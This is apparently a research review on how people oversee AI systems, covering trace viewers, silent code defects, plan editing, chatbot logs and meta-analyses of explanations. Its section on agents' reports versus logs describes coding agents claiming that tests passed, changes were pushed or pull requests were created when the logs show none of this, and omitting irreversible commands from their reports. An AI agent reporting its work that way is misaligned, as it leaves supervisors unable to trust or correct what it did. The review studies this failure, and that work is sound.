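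VibeTrace, a viewer for coding agents, draws a run as a branching diagram. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, tested it on 20 people with ten multiple-choice questions, each about an excerpt from a run. People answered 95% of questions correctly with the diagram, taking 44 seconds on average, compared with 76% and 100 seconds with the plain log.

This comes closer to error detection, because some questions were about where an error was or what had caused it. But these questions revealed that there was an error, and the answer options narrowed the search. Participants were also given excerpts, so they didn't have to do most of the reading. The diagram probably helps a developer who already knows that a run has failed and wants to find out why. The experiment did not test whether it would alert someone to a failure they did not suspect.

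### Visible and silent failures

If people look closely only when they have a reason to, the signs of failure in an interface may matter as much as the layout of the trace. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues studied this in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) with 36 programmers, who each had a coding agent write six Python functions. Two functions were correct, two had a silent defect that the automatic checks missed, and two had a defect that made the checks fail, with a comment pointing out the problem. Participants could not move on until the checks passed, so they could hardly ignore a visible failure.

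Although the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality, participants fixed just 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they did not fix (79%), they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was hardly higher when they did fix the defect.

Laziness does not explain this. Participants nearly always did some checking of their own, and Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far it got.

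| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required test | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted check of this kind.

In one task, the function had to add up a club member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again did not reveal the defect, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero. To think of that test, a participant had to consider what could be wrong with this particular function. In 23 of the 71 tasks, participants used only general checks, such as asking the agent to check its own code.

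The experiment varied the signs of failure but not the explanations, so it can't show whether a better trace would have helped. It still bears on observability, which includes being able to tell when a system is wrong. The defective code was on the screen throughout, but participants had no sign that it needed a closer look, and the passed checks, although accurate, suggested that it didn't. People can therefore miss an agent's errors even when the interface shows everything the agent produced. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that designers make clear what a passed check establishes and which requirements remain untested.

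A visible failure may make people more watchful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases (50%) when it came in the task right after a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the researchers call the pattern suggestive.

Participants caught 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure. If their alertness had simply worn off, detection should have fallen back to about that level, not to 9%, which is a further reason to doubt that explanation. Some defects were also far harder than others, with resolution rates between 8% and 75%. The difference survived an adjustment for task difficulty, but a sample this small can't separate a short-lived effect from an unlucky group.

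Seeing their own results may have helped participants more. After three tasks, they learned how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. Their checks were better targeted, though no more frequent. Everyone got this feedback, so practice could account for some of the improvement. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

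### Taking part in the plan

Users can oversee an agent before it finishes a run. The 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) also set limits in advance and worked out plans with their agents. Correcting a plan should take less effort than searching a long trace for the consequences of a bad one.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 248 people used an agent that carried out simulated everyday tasks, such as setting alarms and booking flights. The researchers randomly chose which participants could edit the agent's plan and which could approve or correct each action. Three of the six tasks came with a sound plan and three with a flawed one.

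People could hardly tell sound plans from flawed ones. Among those who could not edit, between 81% and 97% trusted each sound plan, and between 79% and 97% trusted each flawed one. Letting people edit did not change this. In all four groups, people trusted a sound plan or distrusted a flawed one in about half of the cases, the same as if they had trusted every plan.

The effects of taking part depended on where the error was:

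| Task | What went wrong | User's part | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting alarms | Nothing in the original plan | Editing the plan | 95% | 75% |
| Exchanging currency | Two transactions in one step of the plan | Editing the plan | 0% | 10% |
| Trip to Japan | The agent chose an unsuitable itinerary | Approving each action | 6% | 23% |

Each row compares people who had only that form of involvement with people who had none. Editing plans spoiled some good ones and fixed a few bad ones. Approving actions helped most when the agent departed from a sound plan, though more than three-quarters of the trips still went wrong. Across all six tasks, the success rate was 54% when the agent worked alone and 56% when people took part in both stages. Taking part also required more mental effort.

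The currency plan shows why a readable plan may not be enough for people to predict what an agent will do. This agent could carry out only one action per step, so when one step called for two transactions, it skipped one. A tutorial had explained the rule, but the plan made sense as English, and most people left the step unchanged. He et al. suggest displaying the predicted action beside each step, which would make the missing transaction easier to notice.

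The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model far weaker than those in current agents, and many of its failures were crude. A better agent would need less correction, so editing its plans might do more harm than good. Its remaining errors could also be harder to spot.

In a later experiment on live websites, *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people supervised an agent under four strategies, which differed in how they divided the work and how closely they involved the user. The agent took fewer problematic actions under strategies built around a plan, but people were not correspondingly better at stopping such actions once they were visible. A plan may therefore protect users mainly by preventing mistakes.

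People were more likely to step in when they recognised that a risky moment called for their judgement. Requiring approval before every click gives the user full control, but the request looks the same whether the click is harmless or sends money to the wrong account.

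## Evidence from real use: logs, interviews and surveys

In most experiments, researchers put an explanation on the screen and ask people to do a task with it. Even then, some participants look at it for only a few seconds, as in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025). At work or at home, nobody asks people to use an explanation, so laboratory results can't establish how often they open, read or act on one by choice. Logs, interviews and surveys give some idea, but with far less control over other differences between the people compared.

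An experiment comes closer to real use if participants can skip the explanation. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes one by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School, in which people acted as loan officers and judged real requests for $10,000. They could find out why an AI had flagged one borrower as riskier than another, which might have revealed that race or gender played a part. They often chose not to look, especially when their bonus depended on repayment. Saving effort may explain some of this, but people may also have avoided the explanation because evidence of bias would have made it awkward to follow profitable advice.

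### How often people question a chatbot

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message. The conversations came from two collections. ShareChat holds conversations that people had shared publicly, here from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. WildChat holds ChatGPT conversations from people who had agreed to the collection. A language model sorted the replies into four groups:

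- **Accepting:** the user carries on without visibly questioning the answer.
- **Checking:** the user asks for evidence or confirmation, for example "Are you sure?"
- **Challenging:** the user says the answer is wrong or offers a different one.
- **Not qualifying:** the answer contains nothing to check, or the reply doesn't engage with it.

About three-quarters of the pairs qualified. Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of these (30.3% in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat).

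The rate depends on how accurately the model labeled the replies. One person reviewed a sample and agreed with 89% of the "checking" labels, 92% of the "challenging" labels and 81% of the "accepting" labels. If all the mistaken "accepting" labels were really checks or challenges, the true rate would be about 40%. Some of those labels were probably on replies that should not have qualified, so the error is likely smaller.

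Biswas and Lin then looked for features of an answer that were associated with questioning. They adjusted for the topic, the length of the answer, the model and the point in the conversation. In the table, 1.10 means that the ratio of checking (or challenging) to accepting was 10% higher when the answer had the feature.

| Feature of the answer | Checking | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1.83 | 2.09 |
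| Web address (with a coarser adjustment for the model) | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| Disclaimer | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Suggestion to verify | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Reasoning trace | 1.21 | 1.28 |
| Mention of research, reports or experts | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Uncertain wording | 1.10 | 1.04 |

Most features were associated with both kinds of questioning. Only uncertain wording was clearly more associated with checking than with challenging, and the difference was slight. Reasoning traces had no consistent association. Users challenged answers that came with a trace more often in ShareChat (1.50) but less often in WildChat (0.86). These associations don't show that a feature *caused* the questioning. For instance, chatbots may supply links mainly on disputed subjects, where people would argue anyway.

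Among the qualifying answers, 31.9% appealed to research, reports or experts, but only 1.33% contained a web address for users to open. Correcting for falsely detected appeals still leaves about 16 appeals for every address. The collections don't preserve everything users saw, so some answers may have had sources on the original screen.

Much of the questioning occurred in a few conversations. In the top tenth of conversations with at least five qualifying exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. Such conversations made up 14.0% of those that began with a request for technical help and 5.2% of those that began with a writing task. The verification theory would predict this difference, because someone who gets faulty code can run it and see it fail.

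### What a log leaves out

A log of messages doesn't record what people privately believe or what they do afterwards, and these logs also don't record whether anyone clicked on a source. Suppose a chatbot tells a traveller that she needs no visa, and she replies by asking for a packing list. Her reply counts as accepting the answer, but she may believe it, doubt it and plan to call the embassy, or have looked it up already. Another traveller may write "Are you sure?" and then book the flight whatever the chatbot replies.

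Biswas and Lin did not test whether the answers were right, so the 28.7% rate could be too low or too high. A user who disputes a correct answer counts the same as one who catches a mistake. The data also exclude any answer that got no reply, whether the user left satisfied or gave up on the chatbot.

More detailed records are also a poor measure of understanding. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) tested a tool for judging whether an algorithm is fair. How often people clicked on or hovered over explanations did not correlate with their understanding, because both curious and confused people did so frequently.

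*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used eye-tracking and found that explanations drew people's gaze, partly away from the shift plan they were supposed to judge, but did not significantly change how often they accepted the AI's advice. The paper concludes that the explanations merely reassured people. That is possible, but someone who reads an explanation carefully and finds it sound will also accept the advice.

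### Agents' reports and their recorded actions

Logs of AI agents are more informative because they contain the agent's actions as well as its account of them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the two in a public collection of 5,851 real coding sessions and found that one action in eleven was mentioned in the final reports. Some omission is inevitable, since the median session had 59 actions and the median report contained four claims. The figure also partly reflects how they counted. Each claim could match only one action, so "I updated all twelve files" would leave eleven updates counted as unmentioned.

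The average also doesn't show whether reports mention the most important actions. The sessions included 1,148 commands that looked irreversible, such as deleting a folder and its contents. A supervisor would want to know about those, even if they didn't care which files an agent opened.

The researchers also gave a language model each report and asked it to infer which types of action the agent had taken and how many of each. The model scored 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer who knows the project might infer more.

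Some reports described work that the log did not contain:

| Claim in the agent's report | Actions in the log |
|---|---|
| "All tests pass." | Searches through the test files, but no test run |
| "Pushed changes to remote, synced with local." | Edits and a status check, but no upload |
| "Created PR #117." | Checks on an automated run, but no command to create a pull request (a proposed change to the code) |

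A supervisor who reads only the report would assume each of these was done. When the researchers compared 99 claims with the logs by hand, they found support for 36. The sample was drawn from claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle, so this result doesn't give an error rate for all claims. The language model they used to check claims found support for 66 of the same 99, so asking a second AI to verify an agent's report may make the report seem better supported than it is.

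Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether reports follow what the agent did or what it had planned to do. They reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences of action types, such as "read" and "write", and calculated

repair = share of the report's sequence found in order in the plan − share found in order in the log

A positive value means the report resembles the plan more than the work. This value tended to be higher when an agent had departed further from its plan (a correlation of 0.55). The researchers conclude that reports drift back towards abandoned plans.

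Part of the trend, however, follows from the definitions. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so any sequence that the report shares with the plan is also in the log. The value then can't be positive, but it has more room to rise as the agent departs from the plan, even if the report was written without regard to the plan or the log. Repeating the calculation with reports swapped between sessions would show how much of the trend is real.

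### How developers check agents' work

Developers often rely on these same plans and summaries. Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025. They rarely watched an agent at work, and most never looked at its reasoning on their own initiative. After the agent finished, they typically made spot checks, such as skimming the list of changes, looking for missing files or asking the agent to draw a diagram of the code.

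Many developers treated the plan as a faithful guide to what the agent had done, and took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions, agents skipped an average of about 28% of their planned steps and sometimes claimed that tests had passed when none had run. One developer compared an agent's changes with its stated reasons and concluded that "it did the right thing based on what it said". Such a comparison can reveal inconsistencies between the reasons and the code, but not a mistake that appears in both.

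How much developers checked depended on the stakes, as the cost-benefit theory predicts. One developer read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, because colleagues would ask about it. Another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Knowledge mattered too, because reading every line is a weak check for someone who can't recognise a mistake. A developer who had released a feature in Go, a programming language that was new to them a month earlier, said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit."

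All 17 interviewees used agents at least weekly, and 12 worked at the same company as the researchers. The interviewees tended to give agents small tasks, which leave less to monitor. The interviews show which shortcuts experienced users take, but not how many errors they miss.

### Who gets explanations at work

Organisations that explain their models may not show the explanations to the people affected. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about 50 people at some 30 organisations and found that engineers used explanations the most, mainly to find faults in their own models. Of eight uses the paper lists, five served engineers, three served staff such as loan officers, and none served the person whose loan or insurance was at issue.

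Interviewees said that some explanations took too long to compute and some could leak private training data. Explanations also often contradicted what experts in the field expected, sometimes because the model had learned a spurious correlation. Some organisations therefore had experts review explanations before users saw them. This may spare users some confusion, but it favours explanations that seem plausible over those that accurately reflect how the model works.

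These interviews took place before chatbots gave written reasons to anyone who asked. They are still useful as history because they describe explanations that helped people fix a model, while most experiments test whether explanations help people judge individual answers.

Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* describes a field study at Tapestry, the fashion company that owns Coach and Kate Spade. The study measured what employees did when they had advice on how many of each product to send to each shop. For half of the decisions, the advice came from a simple rule, a weighted average of the last three weeks' sales, and for the other half it came from a machine-learning model that employees could not readily interpret.

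Employees overruled the simple rule more often. They made up stories about why it had gone wrong and corrected it accordingly. Where the two algorithms performed about equally well, these corrections led to more empty shelves and lower revenue. But employees knew that colleagues had helped develop and test the machine-learning model, and the researchers think this is partly why they accepted it. The study therefore can't isolate the effect of being able to see how an algorithm works, but it does show that understanding a rule can make people too confident about correcting it.

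### Explanations in hospitals

Hospital research has produced many explanations of AI models but little evidence about their use. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of AI for sepsis in intensive care, found 64 studies that reported a method for explaining the model, but few of them connected the explanations to what clinicians did.

Kuang, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences*, interviewed 20 doctors at a Singapore clinic where an AI marks chest X-rays as normal or abnormal and adds a heatmap. The doctors found the heatmap useful for locating a single abnormality, but one said "I'm scratching my head" about heatmaps that highlighted many areas. The clinic had set the tool to miss as little as possible, and it marked 70% of X-rays as abnormal over ten weeks. Doctors who were confident at reading X-rays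 found the tool more valuable, so it may have been least helpful to those who needed the most help. Radiologists still examined every X-ray, so a doctor in doubt could wait for their report.

In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of 65 radiologists who used an AI to look for bleeding in the brain, 51% said they trusted its output when it agreed with them, but only two (3%) trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. That may be reasonable, since only 18% found its false alarms acceptably rare. With so little trust in conflicting results, the tool would correct a radiologist's mistake only if the conflict made them look again. The survey did not measure whether it did.

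Interviews suggest that clinicians want explanations for particular occasions:

- Radiologists in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* wanted to form their own view first and then switch the heatmap on or off.
- The 14 Australian critical-care experts in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* valued explanations mainly in complex or unfamiliar cases.
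- The 23 British clinicians in *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, a study of heart tracings, considered explanations valuable but not essential if the system is accurate.

The radiologists were in effect asking for a two-step workflow, which can reduce overreliance. But these are stated preferences, and doctors who say they want a switch may not use it when they are busy.

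### Where field and laboratory agree

People check selectively in both settings, and disagreement with the AI seems to be one thing that prompts them to check. Dermatologists looked longer at pictures when they disagreed with the AI, and the radiologists who asked for a heatmap switch wanted the AI partly to check for discrepancies with their own reading. Checking selectively saves time, but when a person and an AI make the same mistake, the person has no disagreement to prompt a second look and probably won't open an optional explanation.

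People also treat agreement between AIs as evidence. Teams in the trivia tournament relied on it more than on explanations, and one of the interviewed developers gives two agents the same prompt for added safety. Agreement is weaker evidence if the systems learned from similar data and tend to make the same errors.

Field and laboratory findings on reliance conflict less than they seem to. In many experiments, people follow wrong advice, while the Tapestry employees and the radiologists resisted advice. But participants in the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed also rejected most of the correct advice they disagreed with. Professionals may resist more because they have seen a tool's past mistakes and must answer for their own.

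Selection could bias these findings in either direction. People may publish a conversation because they caught the chatbot making a mistake, which would exaggerate how often users object. Kuang and colleagues interviewed only doctors who had used the tool at least once, so they missed anyone who had ignored it from the start. Even field experiments with random assignment depend on who agrees to take part. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) tested ways of presenting job recommendations, some with explanations, by emailing 150,000 French job seekers, of whom 30,973 clicked to consent. People who ignore such an email may well ignore explanations too.

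Errors that nobody notices are even harder to account for. If a developer never corrects an agent's code, the log doesn't show whether the code was sound or the developer missed a defect. In an experiment, researchers know where the errors are because they put them there. To get comparable evidence from real use, they would have to audit a random sample of the work that people accepted.

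## What pooled analyses of the experiments show

An experiment with 50 people can easily miss a small benefit or show one that is due to chance. A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments to estimate the average effect more precisely. Haag pooled 33 studies from 27 articles, three times as many articles as an earlier analysis of the same question. AI with explanations helped people considerably compared with no help, but hardly more than AI without explanations did.

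### How pooling works

The experiments use different tasks, so the analyst first converts each result into a standardised mean difference (SMD), measured in units of the spread of individual scores. The pooled effect is a weighted average:

pooled effect = sum over studies of [weight × SMD] / sum of the weights

weight = 1 / (chance variation in the study's SMD + variation in the true effect between studies)

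The second term in the weight makes this a random-effects analysis. It allows for the true effect of explanations to be larger on some tasks than on others, so the pooled figure is the average of many different effects. Because the term is the same for every study, small studies get more weight than their size alone would give them. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, for example, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) gave 16% of the weight to a comparison with 312 people and 4% to one with 23.

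Heterogeneity is disagreement between studies beyond what chance would produce. Analysts report it as I², the share of the variation in results that is not due to chance. When I² is high, the average result may describe few of the individual experiments well.

Risk of bias is the danger that a study's methods have distorted its result. Haag rated this risk in each study with a standard checklist for randomised trials. The checklist covers, for instance, whether the researchers really assigned people at random, whether they dropped participants afterwards, and whether they could have picked which results to report.

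### What explanations add to the AI's answer

People who had an AI with explanations did better than people who worked alone by 0.52 (95% interval 0.28 to 0.76), but the AI's answers could account for all of this gain. A comparison of 7,706 participants who all had an AI's answers isolates the effect of the explanations. Those who also had explanations did better by 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) than those who had only the answers.

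If individual accuracy has a spread (standard deviation) of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 means that explanations add 0.9 points. In the experiments with an AI that Schemmer and colleagues pooled, the spread was mostly between 5 and 12 points. With a spread of 10, a loan officer who decides 100 files would get about one more right because of the explanations. The AI and its explanations together would give her about five more correct decisions than working alone. A randomly chosen participant with explanations would score higher than a randomly chosen participant without them about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect.

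The conversion is rough because the spread of scores depends on how many questions each person answers. If everyone has a true accuracy of 70%, luck alone produces a spread of about 14 points on a 10-question test and 6 points on a 50-question test. The same one-point gain is therefore an SMD of 0.07 on the shorter test and 0.15 on the longer one.

Haag's further analyses compare groups of studies:

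| Explanations compared with AI alone | SMD | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| Feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Studies with weaker methods reported larger benefits. Without the studies at high risk of bias, the pooled effect falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant (−0.01 to 0.15). Only four studies were at high risk, and they supplied nine of the 68 comparisons, so something else about their tasks could explain the difference. In the comparison with people working alone, however, the studies with better methods reported the larger effect (0.62 against 0.37), though that difference could be due to chance. Haag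 rated a study as low risk if its only fault was the lack of a published analysis plan. This is lenient, since researchers without a plan can try several analyses and report the best one.

The differences between types of explanation were not significant (p = 0.49), but this doesn't show that the types are equally good. The interval for counterfactuals runs from a loss of about two points of accuracy to a gain of about two points, so a designer can't use this evidence to choose between the types.

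Heterogeneity was moderate (I² = 50%). When Haag removed the five most extreme comparisons, I² dropped to 15% and the average effect hardly changed (0.10). Removing extreme results is bound to make the rest look more consistent. Still, a very small benefit seems to be typical, rather than just the average of large successes and large failures.

### Earlier and broader analyses

Schemmer and colleagues had found almost the same average, 0.07, in a much smaller set of experiments from nine articles. The interval ran from −0.15 to 0.30, so they could not establish any benefit. The agreement with Haag is only limited confirmation because the two analyses share some studies. Two of the 11 comparisons also tested the AI's confidence score, which Schemmer and colleagues counted as an explanation.

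Their analysis, unlike Haag's, includes a prediction interval, which shows where the true effect in a new experiment would probably lie, rather than where the average effect probably lies. It ran from −0.59 to 0.74. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a company that adds explanations to its own system could expect anything from a loss of about six points to a gain of about seven.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (effect size 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (−0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07), so they did not achieve complementary performance. Neither giving explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference, and Vaccaro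 and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to both.

The comparison by Vaccaro and colleagues is weaker evidence about explanations than Haag's, which compared groups within the same experiment. Vaccaro and colleagues compared experiments that had explanations with experiments that didn't, and these also differed in their tasks and participants.

The relative skill of people and the AI mattered much more. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (0.46), and when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with three tasks that Cabrera and colleagues tested in the same way. In one, which used fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In another, which used pictures of birds, people were 81% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. People who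 know a subject well are probably also better at deciding when to overrule an AI. An explanation can't make up for a lack of this ability if people don't know enough to assess the explanation.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the experiments gave explanations little chance to help. They re-examined Vaccaro's 74 papers and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. With both explanations and this feedback, human and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone (0.30, interval −0.18 to 0.48). With explanations but no feedback, they did clearly worse (−0.31, interval −0.48 to −0.11). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

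The idea is plausible, since people can learn what a bad explanation looks like only if they find out which answers were wrong. But the favourable figure comes from 24 results, against 148 for the unfavourable one, and none of the studies randomly assigned feedback. Feedback may be more common in experiments on easier tasks. Feedback is also slow in many real jobs. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

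In the simulator studies reviewed by van de Merwe and colleagues, transparent displays often helped operators judge a machine's proposals. But Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, pooled ten studies of such displays and could not conclude that they improve task performance on average. Ten studies are too few to rule out a benefit, particularly if some displays add facts that operators need and others only give them more to read.

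### Why trust rises more than performance

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. They call this "moderate" in the abstract but weak in the results section, which is the usual label for a correlation of this size. Explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. Even so, if half the people in an experiment had explanations, this correlation would correspond to a standardized mean difference of about 0.4, more than four times Haag's figure for performance.

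A rise in trust does not always change what people do. In the first melanoma study, explanations raised clinicians' trust but barely changed how often they agreed with the AI. In the fact-checking experiment, the correlation between trust scores and following the AI's recommendations was 0.425. If explanations changed behaviour only by changing trust, multiplying this figure by the correlation between explanations and trust would give about 0.08 for the link between explanations and following the AI. This is only a rough estimate because the figures come from different people and tasks, but it shows how quickly an effect can shrink from one step to the next.

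Following the AI more often improves accuracy only when the AI is usually right. Suppose that explanations make people accept five percentage points more of the AI's answers to yes-or-no questions, with the same increase for right and wrong answers. If the AI is right 60% of the time, accuracy rises by 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1 point. If the standard deviation of accuracy is 10 points, this is an SMD of 0.1, about what Haag found. An average gain of this size could therefore arise without anyone getting better at spotting errors. If the AI is right half the time, as in several of the experiments, the same increase in acceptance does not change accuracy.

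Pooling trust scores also treats more trust as better, regardless of how good the system is. Suppose one explanation raises trust in a good model by 0.5 and lowers trust in a flawed one by 0.5, while a second explanation raises trust in both by 0.2. The first is far more useful, but its average effect is zero, compared with 0.2 for the second. Ribeiro and colleagues' wolf study, in which trust fell sharply after explanations revealed that a classifier was bad, would lower such an average.

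The 90 studies also measured different things. Sixty used questionnaires, and Atf and Lewis list the other 30 as using methods such as interviews and observation. This makes it hard to know what a correlation pooled across them means. Atf and Lewis deliberately included both trust that a company tries to instil by presenting selected facts and trust that people form from all the relevant information. They don't report separate results for the two, although only the second kind would help people rely on a system appropriately. They also don't separate experiments that added an explanation at random from surveys in which people rated how explainable a system seemed. In the surveys, people who like a system may rate it highly for both explainability and trust.

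### Opposite effects that cancel

Explanations can change people's decisions a lot without changing their average accuracy. If an explanation leads people to accept five more of the AI's right answers and five more of its wrong ones in every 100 cases, ten decisions change but accuracy stays the same. Schemmer and colleagues describe an experiment by Carton and colleagues in which people judged whether online comments were toxic. Their accuracy was about 52% with or without explanations, but with explanations they missed more toxic comments and wrongly flagged fewer harmless ones, perhaps because they read only the highlighted words. That change would matter a great deal to a website's moderators, but a pooled effect on accuracy doesn't include it.

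Effects can also cancel between tasks. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), Alufaisan and colleagues used the same kind of rule to explain predictions on two tasks. According to Schemmer's analysis, accuracy fell from 63.9% to 60.0% when people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, and rose from 70% to 73% when they predicted incomes. The two changes average to nearly zero, and a designer can't tell from that average which task their own system resembles.

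To separate these cases, analysts would need to know how often people in each experiment accepted the AI's right answers and how often they accepted its wrong ones. Haag could not even include the AI's accuracy as a factor, because most studies either did not report it or showed too little variation in it.

The pooled experiments also cover only part of the research on explanations. Haag included only decisions that are either right or wrong, which leaves out estimates of prices or fetal age. The analysis also omits tests of whether people can predict a model's output, and studies in which the same people worked with and without explanations, as most of the doctors did. It covers feature attributions, examples and counterfactuals, but not the reasons chatbots write or the logs of agents' actions. Vaccaro's collection ends in June 2023. An average from these experiments is therefore weak evidence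 about whether a developer can supervise a coding agent by reading its log.

### Replace explanations or redesign them

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, see the poor record as a sign that the whole approach is mistaken. They mean explanations that someone adds to an opaque model afterwards to help its users, not models that people can read directly or tools that help developers find faults. They argue that the field rests on five false assumptions:

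- Users need to know how an algorithm works in order to trust it.
- AI systems reason in much the same way as people.
- Knowledge comes largely from computation, when people get most of theirs from one another.
- AI can produce reliable knowledge without continual checks by experts.
- Explanations bring people's trust into line with what a system deserves.

The experiments bear most directly on the last of these criticisms, and they mostly support it. Afroogh and colleagues propose that experts test and certify systems instead, much as doctors prescribed acetaminophen (paracetamol) for decades based on trials, without fully knowing how it works. They also want interfaces that make people act, for example by prompting them to explain why a recommendation might be wrong.

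Afroogh and colleagues overstate parts of the case. They cite the study of 457 hospital clinicians, whose accuracy fell by 9.1 points when a biased AI came with heatmaps. But it fell by 11.3 points without them, so the harm came from the bad advice. They also argue that if a simplified model matches the original completely, the original is readable too and the simplified model isn't needed. If it doesn't match, they say, it needs a further model to explain it, and so on without end. This second claim doesn't follow. LIME's picture of the snow was incomplete, but anyone could test it by covering the snow and running the classifier again.

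A doctor can learn from certification that a system is right 95% of the time, which is valuable, but not whether it is wrong about the patient in front of her. She still needs something on the screen, or in her own knowledge, to recognise its errors.

*Healthy skepticism in AI* (Marai, Baaden and colleagues, 2026) argues for keeping visual explanations but changing their purpose. Researchers who design them have long aimed to increase trust because they assumed users would be reluctant to adopt AI. Marai and colleagues now see many users who trust AI too readily, including clinicians who accepted predictions that the developers knew were wrong. Such users won't explore an interactive explanation. One of the group's cancer tools had a gallery of similar patients, which the experts who helped build it loved but the wider audience ignored.

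Warnings therefore have to be visible without a click. In a tool that recommends cancer treatments, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down icon shows how much data supported the recommendation. The screen also shows a second prediction, based on the most similar past patients, beside the model's own to make the clinician stop and think. Marai and colleagues also want displays to show a model's typical failures and any decline in its accuracy over time.

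The article is a research agenda based on experience, and it reports no experiment showing that these features work. The second prediction is promising because people tend to look more closely when they see a disagreement. It could also give false reassurance, since both predictions may rest on the same patients' data and be wrong together.

In the ten datasets that Berger, Analytis and colleagues reanalysed, people already rejected most of the correct advice they disagreed with, so a display that makes clinicians more doubtful of everything would add to those errors. To find out whether the icon avoids this, researchers would have to count how often clinicians reject good and bad recommendations, with and without the icon.
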